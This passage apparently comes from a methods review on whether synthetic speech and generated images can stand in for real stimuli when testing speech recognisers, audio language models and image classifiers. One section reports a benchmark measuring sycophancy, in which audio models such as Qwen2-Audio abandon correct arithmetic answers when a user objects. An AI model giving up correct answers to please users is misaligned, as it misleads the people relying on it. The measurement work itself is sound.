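Two opposite errors may also have helped this copy. The clone was easier than real speech and the channel made it harder, which brought the total close to the right level, but item agreement didn't improve and if anything fell. The effect was similar for Piper, a generator whose speech was 8.6 points too easy. Adding generic noise or room echo raised its worth from 4 to between 31 and 39 but lowered item agreement from .48 to about .40.

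### A second collection and the limits of the comparison

The team repeated the Chatterbox steps on 507 recordings from VoxForge, which identifies recording sessions, so each clone's sample certainly came from the right speaker. Item agreement rose from .31 for the stock voice to .50 for the clone. The worth rose from 8 to 52 (interval 30 to 76), and to 54 with the real channel (26 to 95), compared with 156 for the real recordings. Most of the VoxForge sentences came from the start of a list, but the 192 that the team drew at random gave almost the same gain in item agreement, from .34 to .51.

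The evidence that cloning reproduces item difficulty is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gets the error level right. The Chatterbox stock voice was worth 56 on Common Voice and 8 on VoxForge, where it was 4.5 points too hard. Worth depends on both the generator and the collection of recordings, so an experimenter can't apply the figure from one collection to another.

Some of the disagreement about hard sentences is noise. When the team ran XTTS twice with different seeds, item agreement between the two synthetic versions was only .69. Six recognisers also give an imprecise measure of a sentence's difficulty, which limits the correlation to about .80 even if the true difficulties match perfectly. Correcting for this raises the XTTS figures to .48 for stock voices, .55 for clones and .63 for oracle clones. It would be fairer to compare synthetic speech with a second reading of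 each sentence by the same person, since two human readings probably wouldn't agree perfectly either. Minixhofer and colleagues make a similar check by comparing one half of each real dataset with the other. They dropped word error rate from their measure of realism because even real speech scored low on it.

All the Turkish recordings are of people reading aloud, so the results may not hold for conversation. One of the six recognisers was trained on Common Voice, which could give it an advantage on the real recordings from that dataset, though not on those from VoxForge.

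### Using a few real recordings to correct the rest

Worth describes a synthetic error rate taken at face value. An experimenter who also has real recordings of some of the sentences can correct it. Prediction-powered inference, the statistical method from which Tuncer and colleagues take their idea of an effective sample size, combines a few real measurements with many cheap predictions. In one version, the corrected error rate is

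$$\hat{W} = \bar{r}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{s}_N - \bar{s}_n),$$

where $\bar{r}_n$ is the average error on $n$ real recordings, $\bar{s}_n$ the average on synthetic copies of the same sentences, and $\bar{s}_N$ the average on a much larger synthetic set. The bracket estimates whether the $n$ sentences are easier or harder than usual. A constant gap between synthetic and real speech cancels inside it.

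With the best choice of the weight $\lambda$ and a very large $N$, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times the variance from the real recordings alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and synthetic errors on the same sentence. If we use the published item agreement as a rough value for $\rho$, 100 real recordings would be as precise as about 160 when combined with VoxCPM2's clones, and as precise as about 117 when combined with the stock XTTS voice. VoxCPM2's clones are therefore among the most useful copies for this purpose, although they are worth 3 real recordings on their own.

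### Failures that occur only on synthetic speech

Item difficulty also matters to engineers who use speech synthesis to search for failures. A *false alarm* is a failure on a synthetic clip that doesn't occur when a person says the same thing. Tuncer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lau and colleagues in which 21% to 34% of cases were false alarms.

In their own experiment, Tuncer and colleagues found that 24% of all combinations of recogniser and sentence produced an error only on the synthetic version when they used the XTTS stock voice. The rate was 25% with the clone and 24% with the oracle clone, so better item agreement did not reduce false alarms. The share of false alarms among failures alone must be higher. If synthetic clips caused an error in 60% of the combinations (an invented figure), a rate of 24% would mean that 40% of the failures were false.

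Filtering out the worst clips would be difficult. The difference between a sentence's error rate on the real recording and on the oracle clone had almost no correlation with speaking rate, background noise, pauses or the clone's similarity to the speaker, and only a weak correlation (.18) with sentence length. An engineer who finds a failure on a synthetic clip therefore needs to confirm it with a real recording.

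### The ABX test on natural and synthetic pairs

Tuncer and colleagues' fourth measure tests how well a regression converts error rates on synthetic data into error rates on real data. Like the others, it does not compare the effect of a target property between the two. *Prosodic ABX* (Sun, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. It tests whether 17 networks trained on unlabelled speech distinguish words that differ only in prosody, meaning stress, pitch or tone. In English, for example, "subject" is stressed on the first syllable as a noun and on the second as a verb.

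An ABX test uses three clips. A and B come from one speaker and differ in the target property, such as the stress that distinguishes a noun from a verb. X comes from another speaker and has the same stress as A. The program takes a network's activations for each clip and measures how far A and B each are from X, after stretching the sequences in time so that corresponding sounds line up. The network gets the trial right if A is closer to X than B is. Random guessing gives an error rate of 50%. The test needs no extra training and measures how strongly the contrast shows up in the activations.

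Sun and colleagues ran it on natural recordings and on synthetic versions of the same word pairs. They used Google's standard voices for all three languages and a second generator, Kokoro, for English. The table gives the typical correlation between error rates on natural and synthetic speech across a network's layers, then the increase in error on natural speech when the layer is chosen using synthetic speech. The last column compares the rankings of the networks.

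| Contrast and generator | Correlation across layers | Cost of choosing by synthetic speech | Ranking agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese pitch accent, Google | .93 | 0.04 points | .81 (.53 to .93) |
| Mandarin tone, Google | .93 | 0.07 points | .52 (.10 to .89) |
| English stress, Google | .50 | 0.76 points | .35 (−.15 to .79) |
| English stress, Kokoro | .85 | 0.47 points | .61 (.25 to .82) |

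Synthetic speech predicts the best layer well for Japanese and Mandarin, but less reliably for English. The English ranking agreement with Google's voices isn't statistically significant. Kokoro's figures look better, but the intervals for the two rankings overlap so much that the generators may be equally good. The English networks were also hard to rank because the middle half of their error rates spanned only 1.7 points. Small changes could reorder them even if the synthetic speech closely matched real speech.

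These correlations measure whether the contrast is stronger in the same layers and networks for synthetic and natural speech. They would stay high even if synthetic speech made every contrast twice as easy to detect, so they don't establish how large the contrast is in natural speech. Its size can also differ greatly between sets of natural recordings. When Sun and colleagues left the Japanese words in their sentences instead of cutting them out, the networks' best error rates fell by a median of 9.4 points, but the two rankings still correlated at .91.

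### Two checks with human speakers

Some benchmarks include a small check against human voices. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) does this for SYAUDIO, a benchmark that tests audio language models for sycophancy, defined as giving up a correct answer because the user objects to it. Just over half of the 4,319 questions are synthetic speech, and the rest come from existing audio benchmarks. For the check, three people each recorded 100 of the arithmetic problems, and two models answered both the human and the synthetic versions.

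| Model and measure | Synthetic voice | Three human speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini-Audio, first answer correct | 95% | 95%, 95%, 97% |
| GPT-4o-Mini-Audio, correct answer abandoned | 2.1% | 0%, 1.1%, 2.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio, first answer correct | 47% | 49%, 51%, 47% |
| Qwen2-Audio, correct answer abandoned | 70.2% | 66.5%, 73.1%, 70.4% |

Yao and colleagues describe the human and synthetic results as close, which is fair for the error level. A large fault in the synthetic voice would probably have shown up. But GPT-4o-Mini-Audio abandoned at most two answers per speaker, and Qwen2-Audio's rate, based on about 49 correct first answers, has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Some of Qwen2-Audio's percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of answers (66.5% of 49 is 32.6), so the table may contain averages or mistakes.

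The check can't confirm the benchmark's smaller effects. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues found that models abandoned correct answers an average of 4.8 points less often when synthetic speech was slow and 1.7 points more often when it was fast. The three people did not repeat that comparison, and 100 problems would have been too few to measure such differences reliably.

Wei and colleagues tested whether their results on spoken multiple-choice questions depended on stock voices. They used Chatterbox to clone the voices of one American, one British and one Indian speaker from short recordings, then generated all 400 English questions in each voice. Nobody recorded the questions themselves, so this compares one kind of synthetic speech with another. The table shows how much each model's uncertainty about its answers changed when the accent or the order of the options changed.

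| Model | Option order, stock voices | Option order, clones | Accent, stock voices | Accent, clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E2B | 0.228 | 0.215 | 0.125 | 0.027 |
| Phi 4 | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.155 | 0.194 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.179 | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.101 | 0.132 | 0.060 | 0.053 |

Option order matters more than accent for all five models with both kinds of voice, so the broadest finding holds. The models' ranking by accent sensitivity changes, even though Wei and colleagues say that the relative rankings remain consistent. The rank correlation between the two kinds of voice is −0.10 for accent, compared with 0.70 for option order. Most of the disagreement comes from Gemma 3n E2B, which goes from the most accent-sensitive model to the least, while the other four keep roughly the same order. There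 is only one cloned speaker per accent, so the change could be due to those speakers, the cloning, or chance.

### The same contrast in generated images and photographs

Vendrow and colleagues used photographs to check their finding that the classifier did far worse on empty plates than on plates on grass. They photographed a plate with and without food, on a table and on grass, so that food and grass varied independently.

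They present the photographs as confirmation that the plates' emptiness, rather than the grass, causes the failure. They report the classifier's label for each photograph, not its accuracy over a large set, so the check supports the direction of the effect but can't establish its size. The classifier might recognize 6% of empty plates in photographs, as it did in the generated images, or several times more.

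Comparing results on generated stimuli with results on photographs is less informative when the two sets don't test the same contrast. Balakrishnan and colleagues found different results for skin tone in real portraits and generated faces, but hair length was a confound in the portraits, so portraits balanced for hair length would be a fairer test. In the "Waldo" benchmark, rankings on real and generated scenes disagreed for unexplained reasons, but the two kinds of scene also showed different objects.

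An experimenter can avoid this problem by starting with photographs of one object in two settings and generating a copy of each. The experimenter could then measure how much the network's response changes between settings, first in the photographs and then in the copies, and directly compare the two effect sizes.

### Whether a causal test needs realistic inputs

Some researchers accept less realism because they want to isolate a cause rather than predict everyday performance. Holtermann and colleagues state that they prioritized internal validity (whether the contrast isolates the cause) over ecological validity (whether the conditions resemble ordinary use) in their tests of gender bias. People normally speak to an audio language model directly instead of playing it clips of unrelated speech. But recordings of men and women saying the same words are scarce, and if the words differ, the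 models might be responding to what the speakers said.

Another of their results supports this position. The software they used to change pitch altered the models' choices even when the pitch change was too small for people to notice. According to the published tables, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the stereotypically female adjective for 25.2% of the lowest-pitched voices in the original clips and for 34.2% in what appears to be the processed version. That nine-point increase is larger than the model's original difference between the lowest- and highest-pitched voices, which was 7.9 points. Although processing shifted the rates, the team reports that the difference between low and high voices survived, so they processed both groups in the same way and used the result as their baseline.

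The argument is strongest for the claim that a network responds to a property at all. If a model's answers change when only the pitch changes, the model is sensitive to pitch, however unusual the clips are. But the effect may not be as large in ordinary use. Holtermann and colleagues' collection combines 970 recordings of people with 400 synthetic clips, and the main results pool them. Reporting the gender effect separately for each group would be a useful first check, although the two groups also use different sentences.

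Unrealistic inputs are a bigger problem when an experiment finds no effect. VoxCPM2's clones were so easy to recognise that changing another property of the speech may have little visible effect on the error rate. Suppose a regional accent raises a recogniser's error rate from 2% to 3% on clean synthetic speech, but from 12% to 20% on telephone calls (invented figures). An experimenter who tested only the clean clips might conclude that accent hardly matters. Adding telephone noise to the synthetic clips would help reveal the effect, but measuring it would still require recordings of real callers.

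The follow-up test on natural stimuli that Rust and Movshon recommended can be fairly small if it only needs to confirm the direction of an effect. Suppose a property changes a network's score by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points across pairs. With 100 matched pairs of real stimuli, the standard error is 3 points, which is usually small enough to detect the effect but too large to reliably distinguish it from an effect of 4 points. Halving the standard error would take 400 pairs.
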